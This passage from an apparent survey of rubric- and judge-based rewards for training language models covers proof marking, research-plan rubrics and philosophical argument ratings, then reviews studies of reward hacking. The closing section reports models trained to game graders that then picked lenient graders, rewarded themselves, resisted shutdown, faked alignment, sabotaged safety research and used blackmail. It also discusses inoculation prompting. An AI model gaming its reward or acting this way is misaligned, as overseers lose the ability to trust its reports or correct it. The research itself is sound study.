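|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors the expression | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shows that one factor is even | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shows that one factor is a multiple of 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Combines these facts to get a multiple of 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Under literal marking, the incomplete proof gets 5 marks and the complete one gets 2, so GRPO would reinforce the incomplete proof. The last three checkpoints are meant to establish that the product is a multiple of 6. The complete proof does this in one step, so a judge that marks by each checkpoint's purpose gives it all 7 marks.

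A scheme can list alternative approaches, but only those its writer knows. In ProofBench, the scheme for one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad accepts either of two proofs of a key lemma because the reference solution included both. Experts who reviewed Gemini's schemes complained that partial credit usually followed the official solution's steps. For one problem, a human-written scheme instead gave credit for how strong a bound the student proved, regardless of method.

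The usual fix is to tell the marker to be flexible. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 expert markers of university-level proofs had instructions to give full credit to any complete proof, including one that used a different approach from the reference solution. A prompt for language-model markers in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes the scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script".

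Flexible instructions need a capable judge, though. In Ma and colleagues' tests, o3 had an error of 0.96 with flexible instructions and 1.10 with strict ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error of 1.34 with flexible instructions and 1.23 with strict ones. The small, fast judges that developers prefer for training are the most likely to need strict instructions.

Qu and colleagues made that choice when they trained QED-Nano, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 5,000 olympiad problems. Gemini 3 Pro wrote seven-mark schemes, and gpt-oss-20B marked the proofs with a strict prompt, which had matched human marks better than four alternatives. The prompt is inconsistent about other valid methods. It instructs the judge to give them the marks for equivalent checkpoints, but also to "auto-penalize" omitted rubric steps.

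The model first learned by imitating proofs from the much larger DeepSeekMath-V2, then through GRPO with the judge's marks as the reward.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After rubric rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench | 20.4% | 39.5% | 40.0% |
| ProofBench | 19.5% | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 55.8% | 57.5% | 67.5% |

Rubric rewards added 11.6 points on ProofBench, whose marking schemes and instructions were the templates for those used in training. The rewards added almost nothing on the other proof test, IMO-ProofBench. The model may therefore have learned partly to suit one style of marking. But it also gained 10 points on IMO-AnswerBench, which checks only final answers, so it must have learned some mathematics too.

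Qu and colleagues also had an experienced marker from their own team read a sample of proofs and look for signs of gaming. The marker agreed with the test judge, Gemini 3 Pro, on most problems and found no clear reward hacking. The one large disagreement was over a long geometry calculation with an algebraic error. The marker's review is good evidence for the test scores, but it doesn't show how often the smaller training judge gave undeserved marks. The marker also noticed that the model relied heavily on calculation for geometry problems. Nobody has tested whether strict schemes contribute to such habits.

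### Marking without a scheme

A problem-specific scheme usually starts from a known solution, which open problems don't have. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) therefore trained a judge to mark every proof by the same general criteria, without a reference solution. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, one with minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and one with a fatal error gets 0. Human experts marked a first set of proofs. The judge wrote a report on each proof and earned a reward of 1 minus the absolute difference between its mark and the experts' mark.

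This reward has the same weakness as checking only a final answer, because the mark is the judge's final answer. A judge could correctly give a flawed proof 0 while reporting faults that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the mark. They multiplied the first judge's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct mark based on invented faults received little or no reward. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier also supplied these quality ratings, so ratings from an outside judge would have been stronger evidence.

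The researchers then trained the same model to write proofs. It has to follow each proof with an assessment of its own work, and its reward is

R = 0.76 × (mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the mark it gives itself) × (quality of its assessment)

If a proof is worth 0, the model receives 0.24 for a self-assessment that gives it a 0 and describes the real flaw, and nothing for one that gives it full marks. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1. The extra reward for self-assessment encourages the model to find and fix its mistakes before it finishes. Without this training, the model tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the judge easily found flaws.

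As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for human markers to find. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with repeated automatic checks. The judge examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviewed the faults it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports giving the lowest mark, the proof got that mark. If it confirmed no faults, the proof got a mark of 1. They report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment. But if a proof contains an error that the model consistently misses, this process labels the proof correct and trains the next judge to accept it.

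Human experts marked the final contest proofs, so the scores are a proper outside check. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. This took a great deal of computation. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each, then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

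### Marks or computer-checked proofs

*RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company known in English as RedNote, got a perfect score at the 2026 IMO. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 out of 42 the year before. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Huawei also announced a perfect score, and Xiaohongshu submitted its solutions to the contest's organizers for marking. Only 7 of the 666 human contestants got full marks. The contest can no longer rank the strongest systems, but its problems are still useful for studying training rewards because experts can check every proof.

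The main alternative to a marking scheme is a proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and a program checks every step. A proof that passes is correct, provided the formal statement matches the original problem. Basing the reward on this check avoids the main weaknesses of a language model judge. Confident wording doesn't raise the reward, a Miracle Step fails unless the program can verify it, and any valid proof passes, including the counting proof above.

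The basic reward for a formal proof is all or nothing, whereas a marking scheme can distinguish a proof worth 2 marks from one worth 5. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, GRPO can learn only from those differences in marks. Formal proofs also require translation. Ma and colleagues point out that people teach and publish most mathematics in ordinary language, and that automatic translation from it is unreliable. A proof that passes the checker may also be very hard for a person to follow.

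Results in 2025 did not favor either approach. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025. Developers can combine the two by training on a judge's marks and using a proof assistant for the audit. They would translate a sample of the proofs that got full marks into formal language and count how many pass. A failure might come from the translation, so someone would have to investigate each one, but a proof that passes is correct regardless of which errors the training judge tends to miss.

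## Research plans and philosophical arguments, where no answer can be checked

A proof assistant can determine whether a proof is valid, but no comparable tool exists for research plans or philosophical arguments. A research plan may look sound and still fail in the laboratory, and competent readers may dispute a philosophical argument for centuries. Training models on such work therefore requires another standard of quality. One source is published papers, since their authors have already learned what a project needed, and another is the ratings of a few experts.

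### Turning papers into rubrics

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) builds its training data from research papers. Llama 4 Maverick read each paper and produced up to three records, each with a research goal, a rubric of 15 criteria and a reference solution that summarizes what the paper's authors did. Claude Sonnet 4 then cut each rubric to ten criteria and kept the best record per paper. The training sets cover about 6,900 machine learning papers, 6,600 preprints from eight subjects on the online archive arXiv, and a similar number of medical papers.

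One goal is to design a system that rewrites the documentation of software tools so that language models can use them better. The goal requires the system to be fully automatic, handle many tools and stay up to date as the tools change. The first five criteria repeat these requirements. The other five cover things the goal leaves out, such as trying each tool in varied ways and having a rule for when to stop revising.

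A training judge checks the plan against each criterion and lists which of seven general guidelines the relevant part violates, for example by being vague, overlooking a flaw or costing more than it needs to. A criterion counts as met only if the list is empty, and the reward is the share of criteria met. Plans had grown much longer in early runs, so Goel and colleagues subtracted a full point from the reward for any plan over 750 words. The model could still reason at length before writing the plan.

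They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, using GRPO with eight plans per goal. The training judge was a frozen copy of the same model.

### How a model can learn from its own copy

A model can learn from a judge no cleverer than itself because the judge has the easier job. When the model writes a plan, it sees only the goal, so it has to think of including a stopping rule unprompted. The judge has a criterion that requires one and only has to check whether the plan includes it.

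If the model includes a stopping rule in one plan out of ten, the chance that at least one plan in a group of eight has it is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The judge gives that plan an extra mark, and GRPO makes plans like it more likely. The rubric contains knowledge from the paper, but the model has to produce the plans itself, so if it never writes a stopping rule, there is nothing to reinforce. Goel and colleagues accordingly describe their training as drawing out abilities that the model already had.

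The judge has this advantage only on points the rubric covers. The rubric includes the requirement that a plan have a stopping rule, but the judge must still work out whether the proposed rule would work and whether a simpler design would do as well. On those questions, it has no more information than the writer, apart from anything useful in the reference solution.

A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, scored highest when its training used both the criteria and the guidelines for grading. It then met 29.7% of the criteria, as judged by an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 20.9% after training with the guidelines alone and 19.8% with the criteria alone. The outside judge also applied both, which favors the combined version, but judges without the rubric preferred that version's plans too, in 63% and 69% of comparisons.

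Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the reference solutions made it much worse. The solutions met 24.1% of the criteria. The model met 12.0% before fine-tuning and 3.4% afterwards. It had picked up the solutions' style, down to the same first word, and stopped following even the requirements stated in the goal. Llama 4 Maverick had left many important details out of the solutions, so the model had mostly vague summaries to learn from. As with the clean mathematical solutions that Li, Cao and colleagues tested, a text can be better than the model's own work and still be bad training material.

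### What the experts preferred

Goel and colleagues then recruited 25 machine learning experts to compare the trained and untrained models' plans for 100 goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, at 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in total. In a pilot, one participant had used a language model to do the judging, so the researchers hid instructions in white text in the guidelines to catch anyone who pasted the guidelines into a chatbot.

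| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Likely to produce better results | 73.4% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless steps | 36.4% |

The experts preferred the trained model in these comparisons, which they made before seeing the rubric. Nobody ran this test on Mahmoud and colleagues' medical models, but language models judging without the rubric favored the untrained one. The word limit and early stopping probably both helped the trained model do well with the experts, but no experiment separates their effects.

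The average score rose modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, and the experts found the new plans harder to carry out.

The experts shared a general preference for the trained model's plans, but there was little sign that they agreed about which particular plans were better. All three preferred the same plan for 33 goals, and the trained model won 31 of those. That is close to what we would expect if each expert independently had a 70% chance of choosing the trained model's plan, whatever the goal, which would give about 34 unanimous wins and 3 unanimous losses in 100 goals. Tied scores may hide some agreement.

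The experts also judged 84% of the rubric criteria necessary for a good plan. Some of the others may reflect one team's choices. The documentation rubric requires trial and error that imitates how people learn to use tools, which seems to be just the method used in the paper. A good plan that used another method would lose the mark, just as a valid proof can lose marks for departing from the official solution.

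### Where the graders parted

The training judge's scores kept rising during training, but from about step 120, Claude Sonnet 4's scores for the same plans stopped rising with them. The two judges disagreed most clearly about cost and effort. As training went on, the training judge rated the plans more efficient and Claude rated them less so. The human experts' ratings of feasibility support Claude's assessment. Later plans also contained more superfluous detail, which may have misled the training judge into rating them more specific. The criteria give the judge little help in assessing efficiency or specificity.

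Goel and colleagues used Claude's scores to choose a stopping point, and the experts read plans from step 100. Their 70% result therefore applies to rubric training stopped early using an outside judge's scores. The experts have not seen plans from later in training.

For medicine and the arXiv subjects, only language models judged the plans. Three of them compared whole plans without a rubric. Each field had its own trained model, and the table shows how often each of the three chose that model's plan.

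| Field | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 62.2% | 80.0% | 51.8% |
| arXiv subjects | 55.9% | 64.8% | 29.3% |
| Medicine | 60.7% | 69.1% | 28.5% |

Outside machine learning, Claude chose the untrained model's plans over the trained models' about 70% of the time. But when the rubric was in its prompt, it scored the trained models higher (43.5% to 38.8% in medicine). Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same reversal, though here it appears with only one of the three judges.

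Claude's judgments may deserve less weight, because on the machine learning plans they matched the experts' majority preference only half the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.08 for Claude, 0.27 for Gemini and 0.44 for GPT-5. But a judge that matches experts poorly in one field may do better in another, and no doctor compared the medical plans. Claude was also the judge used to decide when to stop training.

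### Training in one field, testing in another

The next table shows the share of criteria met, averaged over the same three judges, this time with the rubric. Goel and colleagues list identical figures for the arXiv-trained model on arXiv and machine learning goals, probably a copying error, so the table omits that model's machine learning figures.

| Tested on | Untrained | Trained on machine learning | Trained on arXiv | Trained on medicine |
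|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 25.6% | 31.4% | – | 29.8% |
| arXiv subjects | 27.3% | 31.2% | 30.6% | 32.1% |
| Medicine | 39.6% | 41.2% | 40.9% | 45.0% |

Training a model in one field raised its score in that field by 3 to 6 percentage points, a relative gain of 12% to 23%. Much of the gain carried over to other fields. The model trained on medicine even beat the arXiv-trained one on arXiv goals, which come from papers that appeared after the model's release.

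Goel and colleagues conclude that the models learned what makes research plans good in general. That may be right, but the judges applied the same seven guidelines in every field, in the tests as well as in training. A model that had learned to give reasons for each step and specify every detail would score higher in every field, whether or not its reasons were good. However, training on medical papers added about 4 points more than training on the others, so some of what that model learned must have been specific to medicine.

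### Criteria that repeat the question

*PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of the criteria in these rubrics can be inferred from the research goal alone. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked each criterion, it judged this to be true of 31.3% in Goel and colleagues' machine learning set and 34.1% in the arXiv set, compared with 17.4% for RubricHub's science questions and 11.9% for HealthBench. A model could earn those marks by paraphrasing the goal.

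Goel and colleagues can reply that a plan has to respect the stated requirements, and that under their guidelines a plan doesn't get the mark for only saying it will. Whether a plan can earn marks by paraphrasing the requirements then depends on how strictly the training judge applies the guidelines. Goel and colleagues found that small judges were too lenient unless told to list a plan's weaknesses first.

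PaperGym reduces the share of criteria that repeat the question to 3.7% by writing the question from a paper's aims and background, and the reference answer from its methods and experiments. Wang, Lu and colleagues first showed each rubric to the teacher in self-distillation, then used it for the GRPO reward. Qwen3-8B's average score on five tests rose from 33.7 to 38.6 with both stages, compared with about 35.9 with either stage alone. Training the model to imitate the reference answers lowered its score to 32.8.

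They also trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B on their own data and another on RubricHub's science questions. In three-way comparisons, a language model preferred the plans from the copy trained on their data 58.1% of the time, those from the RubricHub copy 28.2% and those from the original model 13.7%. This supports their data over RubricHub's, but it doesn't show that removing the repeated criteria made the difference. They also didn't train a model on Goel and colleagues' data for comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the criteria, measured how many repeated the question and graded the five tests, and no human experts took part.

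### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

A paper at least reports what happened when somebody carried out a plan, but philosophy has no such record. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) define a conceptual question as one that has no accessible right answer and no agreed method of finding one, but on which people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Examples include whether humans have free will and many questions about the risks of advanced AI.

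The LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) dataset is based on the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. People who disagree about utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one with the best total consequences, can agree that some objections to it are serious and others miss the point. Objections are also easier to judge when it is clear what position they respond to. For example, the difficulty of comparing infinite amounts of happiness is a fair objection to utilitarianism in general, but nearly irrelevant to someone who has proposed it only for finite cases.

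*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) explains why the index was built. Its developers hope that AI systems will do much of the work of making AI safe. A lot of this work can't be checked by experiment or proof, and models tend to be worse at such tasks because training depends on reliable feedback. Whether the help comes in time may depend on how soon models become good at this work relative to when they gain dangerous abilities, so the developers want to improve this skill selectively. One difficulty is that in their tests, the models that judged arguments best were mostly the ones that were best at everything else.

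By August 2026, LMCA contained 560 positions, 1,461 critiques of them and 2,140 expert ratings. One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie has a moral obligation to marry Madeline, and that her beliefs are never wrong. The conclusion is that Bertie really ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique begins in almost the same words but places the hidden "ought" in the second premise, because saying that all her beliefs are true implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts gave this one 0.95, 1 and 1.

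The experts score each critique on seven scales. Centrality measures how much the position depends on the claims under attack, and strength measures how far the critique refutes them. Suppose the position is that Z is 75% likely, because X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and either would establish Z. Refuting X lowers the probability of Z to 50%, a fall of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique refutes X completely, its strength is 1, and centrality times strength is 1/3. If the critique only halves the case for X, the product is 1/6. The experts start from this product when they set the overall score, then adjust for clarity, insight, errors and irrelevant material.

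The position comes with no list of expected points, so a critique can't earn marks just by mentioning the right topics. But unlike Goel and colleagues' judge, this judge has to determine on its own whether the critique succeeds.

### Learning from a number

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (August 2026) describes an attempt to teach that skill from the ratings alone. The experts had written few comments, and fully explaining each rating would take far more work than giving it. So the researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to read a position and a critique and give one digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first.

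They calculated the model's rating by averaging the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Training only on that average would not have distinguished a model that split its probability evenly between 0 and 9 from one that split it evenly between 4 and 5, since both average 4.5. They therefore trained the model to match a bell curve centered on the expert's rating, which penalized near misses only slightly.

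Their main measure was ranking error. If the expert rates two critiques of the same position 0.9 and 0.2, a model that ranks them the wrong way round has an error of 0.7, a model that ties them has 0.35, and a model that ranks them correctly has 0. The overall error is the average over pairs and then over positions. On the 2025 version of the dataset, random ratings had an error of 0.173, and GPT-5, the best model at the time, had 0.080.

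The researchers divided the data into training and test sets in five different ways. Training for three epochs, meaning three passes through the training set, reduced the error in all five and closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. They then trained for longer on one of the five splits:

| Test critiques | Before training | 3 epochs | 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
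| Mandarin translation | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The twelve-epoch version learned from only 262 critiques, because the researchers had set some aside for validation. By the end it reproduced its training ratings almost perfectly, but it also improved on critiques it had never seen. Training on a few hundred ratings without explanations halved the error, though this is only one split, and the other four may not improve as much. The model could probably already tell good critiques from bad ones to some extent, and learned from the ratings to use that ability rather than to do philosophy. The researchers also interpret the result this way.

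Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques. On one test set, the experts had scored 58 model-written critiques at 0.1 or less. Before training, the judge scored 29% of these at 0.9 or more, compared with 10% of the equally bad critiques written by people. After three epochs, it scored none in either group that high. A judge that had learned to score everything lower would also produce this result. The fall in ranking error is better evidence that the judge improved, because lowering every score equally leaves the ranking unchanged.

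### Changing the words but not the argument

The improvement might come from recognizing writing style rather than from judging critiques better. Model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, and the long ones its makers wrote are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could probably do well by noticing the style. A judge that learned only to mark down a language model's smooth, confident prose would rank most of these pairs correctly.

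To test this, the researchers paraphrased the test critiques and also translated them into Mandarin. The trained judge kept its advantage on the paraphrases, and its ratings hardly changed. Results on the translations were mixed after three epochs, and the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five splits. Longer training may help. The researchers tried it on one split, and the error on the translations fell almost as low as on the English originals.

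These tests show that the judge had not memorized particular wording. But a faithful paraphrase preserves more than the argument, including how many objections the critique raises, how specific they are, and whether it gives an example. If weak critiques tend to raise several general worries and strong ones pursue a single flaw, a judge could learn that pattern and apply it equally well in Mandarin. Ratings can also be consistent across wordings and still be wrong. The untrained judge's ratings barely changed under paraphrasing either, yet it gave top scores to worthless critiques.

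A harder test would use pairs like the Aunt Dahlia critiques, which share an opening, a tone and a diagnosis but differ in which premise they identify as faulty. Each pair would have one sound critique and one unsound one in the same style, which would show more directly whether the judge follows the argument.

### Training a writer against the judge

Such a judge is eventually meant to set the reward for a model that writes arguments. The researchers call this the natural next step and expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. No one appears to have published the experiment as of early December 2026. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses LMCA, but only to test how well models judge critiques.

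The worry is reasonable, because the people and models that wrote the critiques in LMCA were not aiming for a high score from this judge. Training a model against the judge would produce new kinds of critique and reinforce whichever scored well. Before fine-tuning, the judge tended to overrate polished but poor critiques, which is the kind of weakness such a model could exploit. Fine-tuning corrected that weakness only for the kinds of critique in the dataset.

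Experts can't set the reward during training because rating a short critique takes 5 to 15 minutes. A training step with eight critiques of each of 64 positions, about the scale Goel and colleagues used, would need 512 ratings, or roughly 85 hours at ten minutes each. But experts could audit the training, since rating 50 new critiques at a checkpoint would take about a day.

A stronger model could provide a cheaper check between audits. Cooper and colleagues report that a model given the rubric and three rated critiques of a position can fairly accurately rate a fourth that another model has just written. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led their index with 73.6 out of 100. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and the rest comes from a logical consistency test and a set of decision theory questions.

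### Whose judgment the ratings carry

One person, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. Other experts rated some of the same critiques, so their ratings can be compared with Cooper's. In the 2025 version, three of them had rated more than 100 critiques each. Their ratings differed from Cooper's by an average of 0.139 to 0.159 on a weighted measure that combines the seven scales. Ratings from GPT-5, the best model, differed by 0.204 to 0.211 on the same critiques, so the experts were closer to Cooper, but not by a wide margin.

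Four to six experts rated another test set of 52 critiques, then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. They were told to change a rating only because of the arguments, never because others disagreed. Their ratings differed from the eventual average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterward. Most of the large disagreements arose because the experts had read the position or critique differently. In one case, they agreed on how strong a critique was but disagreed about whether its conclusion was true, which is what the makers had hoped for.

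Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the view that lack of money doesn't make people less free because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with one whose government removed them at birth, and its point is that it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, and the others gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The critique depends on this intuition and will seem weak to people who don't share it.

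Another case involved a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by moving households. The critique's objection was that people have a right to choose where they live. The four overall scores were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. Experts will call this objection weak or a serious problem depending on whether they think anyone making the proposal must already have considered it.

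A judge trained on Cooper's ratings learns to score the argument about legs at about 0.35. The bell curve used in training allows for some uncertainty, but it is centered on that rating and gives little weight to the other experts' scores. If the judge then sets the reward, the writer learns to avoid arguments of that kind. Cooper may be right, but three of the four experts disagreed, and the judge would be trained as if Cooper's rating were a fact about quality. Where several ratings exist, developers could train the judge to predict their spread, or leave contested critiques out of the reward. But most critiques have only one rating, so nobody knows which are contested.

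The LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results. The makers estimate that a perfect judge would score only about 85 because the experts' ratings are noisy. A model that scored well above that would probably be predicting the raters' habits as well as the quality of the arguments.

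The experts who rated LMCA are mostly colleagues who work on AI safety and decision theory, so their agreement may partly reflect what they have read and discussed together. Adding raters from the same circle would not fully solve this. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might give different results. A panel that included philosophers from rival schools could test this at modest cost by rating the same 52 critiques without discussing them first.

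## Whether learning to please a grader spreads to other behaviour

Gaming a grader makes a model's answers worse on the kind of task it trained on. It could also change how the model behaves elsewhere, because fine-tuning on one narrow habit sometimes changes a model's behaviour in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which models learned to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Because insecure code can hurt people, the experiment doesn't show whether harmless cheating has the same effect.

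### Harmless tasks with a stated grading method

Taylor, Chua and colleagues tested this in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They wrote more than a thousand short exchanges in which a user sets a small task, such as a poem or a simple function, and explains how the answer will be graded. Each answer satisfies the grading method but neglects the purpose of the task. In *How Hard Is It to Inoculate Against Misalignment Generalization?*, Jose (2026) quotes an exercise of this kind in which the user wants a heartfelt thank-you note for a dinner party and will score it by counting words such as "grateful" and "wonderful". The answer repeats each of those words three times in a row.

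Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-4.1 and two of Qwen3 on these exchanges, and trained comparison models on ordinary, good answers to the same requests. The models that had learned to hack also did so in new settings. Given a choice of graders, they tended to choose less knowledgeable ones, and when they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them high marks. GPT-4.1 also behaved differently on questions that involved no grader. It described setting up a dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband and tried to avoid being shut down. Not all of the other models changed in this way.

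*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* measures a narrower kind of spread, from minor cheating to serious cheating. Each of its 8,993 tasks describes a job, the available commands and exactly how the reward is calculated, and states that the shortcut is forbidden. GPT-4.1 learned from examples where the shortcut did only minor harm, comparable to a bad weather forecast that leaves someone in the rain for 20 minutes. On tasks where the shortcut did serious harm, its rate of successful hacking rose from 28% to 78%. In a separate run that trained it only on tasks without oversight, its rate on tasks where it had to evade oversight rose from 23% to 50%.

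These effects are large, but the tasks all share one structure, so GPT-4.1 may have learned to pick whichever commands raise the reward in this format without becoming more willing to do harm elsewhere. The model also already cheated on 28% of the serious tasks before the training, so the training strengthened an existing tendency.

In both experiments, the researchers deliberately chose examples of cheating. A developer is more likely to include some by accident, for instance when a stronger model writes the sample answers. Wang (2026) built a small environment, Countdown-Code, where a program can check both whether a model solved the arithmetic and whether it tampered with the test. A small fraction of cheating examples in the fine-tuning data was enough to teach the model to cheat.

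### Permission to take the shortcut

Imitating someone else's hacks is different from discovering that hacks are rewarded. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in which they used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding environments from Anthropic's own training. The environments had known flaws, such as letting a program exit before the tests ran, and the researchers made sure the model knew about them. After learning to exploit the flaws, the model also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims.

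When the training prompt described the shortcut as acceptable, the model still learned to take it, but much less of the other misconduct followed. This technique is called inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, define it as changing the training prompts to explicitly request the unwanted behavior, for example by instructing the model to hard-code its program to pass the tests. Developers then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

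A plausible explanation is that a model learns from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so making cheating more likely also makes the other conduct more likely. If the instructions permit the shortcut, taking it isn't cheating, and the association doesn't apply.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took 103 coding problems and made the test cases wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at two ways around the tests, and GRPO rewarded passing the tests. They averaged ten measures of misconduct. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor, and the other two tested whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being installed, or frame a colleague for a compliance violation. Misconduct rose at about the time the model began to hack. With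 a prompt that called hacking acceptable, misconduct stayed close to the level of models that had never learned to hack.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterward, the model spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, and was more approving of its own hacks. But once it had learned to hack, it behaved worse than hacking models that were not trained on the documents. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs for the other models. The documents had already raised one of the ten measures before reinforcement learning began, but the difference remained without that measure.

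So a model can endorse an explanation of why something is harmless and still generalize from it as if it were harmful. The result comes from one model in one environment, and Jose and Stastny note that larger or more specific collections of documents might work better.

### Where permission falls short

The inoculation result doesn't hold everywhere. Jose and Stastny note that an earlier outside replication, with other models, found no measurable benefit. The realism of the hacks may also matter. Jose fine-tuned models on subtler hacks, including programs that looked reasonable and contained hidden code to pass the listed tests, but would probably fail on new inputs. Asking the model to "reward hack whenever you can" and calling this desirable made little difference to how often it faked agreement with its developers. A long prompt with full examples of the hacks, adapted from the one that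 had produced the training data, did work. Jose attributes this to a vague permission not specifying which features of a complicated answer it covers. A developer who could describe the hacks in that much detail could often remove them from the training data instead.

Permission can also hide misconduct without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful examples with inoculation prompts. The models then behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved again when the test prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if the test prompt was innocent or meant the opposite.

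They found the same pattern when they diluted bad examples with good ones, training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On standard questions, even models trained on up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers no more than 0.4% of the time for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. But when the prompt asked for answers to the same questions in the format of a piece of code, models trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

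These experiments trained models to imitate examples. Conditional misconduct was less common when the models trained on text they had written themselves or on examples that included reasoning, although neither feature eliminated it. Reinforcement learning usually has both features, which is a reason to expect less conditional misconduct there.

Measuring the benefit is also difficult because researchers train an inoculated model with one prompt and test it with another. This change alone can make the model show less of anything it learned. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* describes an attempt to correct for this by rephrasing the inoculation prompt throughout training. With the rephrased prompts, the model showed more of both the good and the bad traits when tested.

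### Differences between model families

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* separates a model's ability to hack from its tendency to do so. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable test, fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of those kinds, and tested them on the other 13.

| Model | Exploits used when asked to look for them | Exploits used when not asked |
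|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | about 35% | about 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | about 35% | under 5% |

The two models were equally good at finding new exploits on request, so a difference in skill doesn't explain the gap. GPT-OSS had picked up a general habit from the examples, while Qwen 3 mostly used what it had learned when told to. Qwen 3 models had also been very slow to learn hacking in EleutherAI's reinforcement learning runs. The comparison covers only one model from each of two families, and it doesn't identify which part of their earlier training matters.

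It also measures only whether hacking spreads to more hacking. In reinforcement learning on varied coding tasks, the larger GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack and did so on some new tasks too, with almost no change in its other behaviour. A model that readily learns to cheat habitually at coding therefore doesn't necessarily learn to blackmail. Most of the medical experiments with rubrics used Qwen models, so applying results from GPT-4.1 or Llama to those experiments is risky.

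### Good answers with bad reasoning

The examples so far all involved answers a careful grader would have rejected. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, asked what happens when every answer is acceptable. Each of their coding problems came with a few test cases, one of them wrong, so a program could pass them all only by making an exception for the wrong one.

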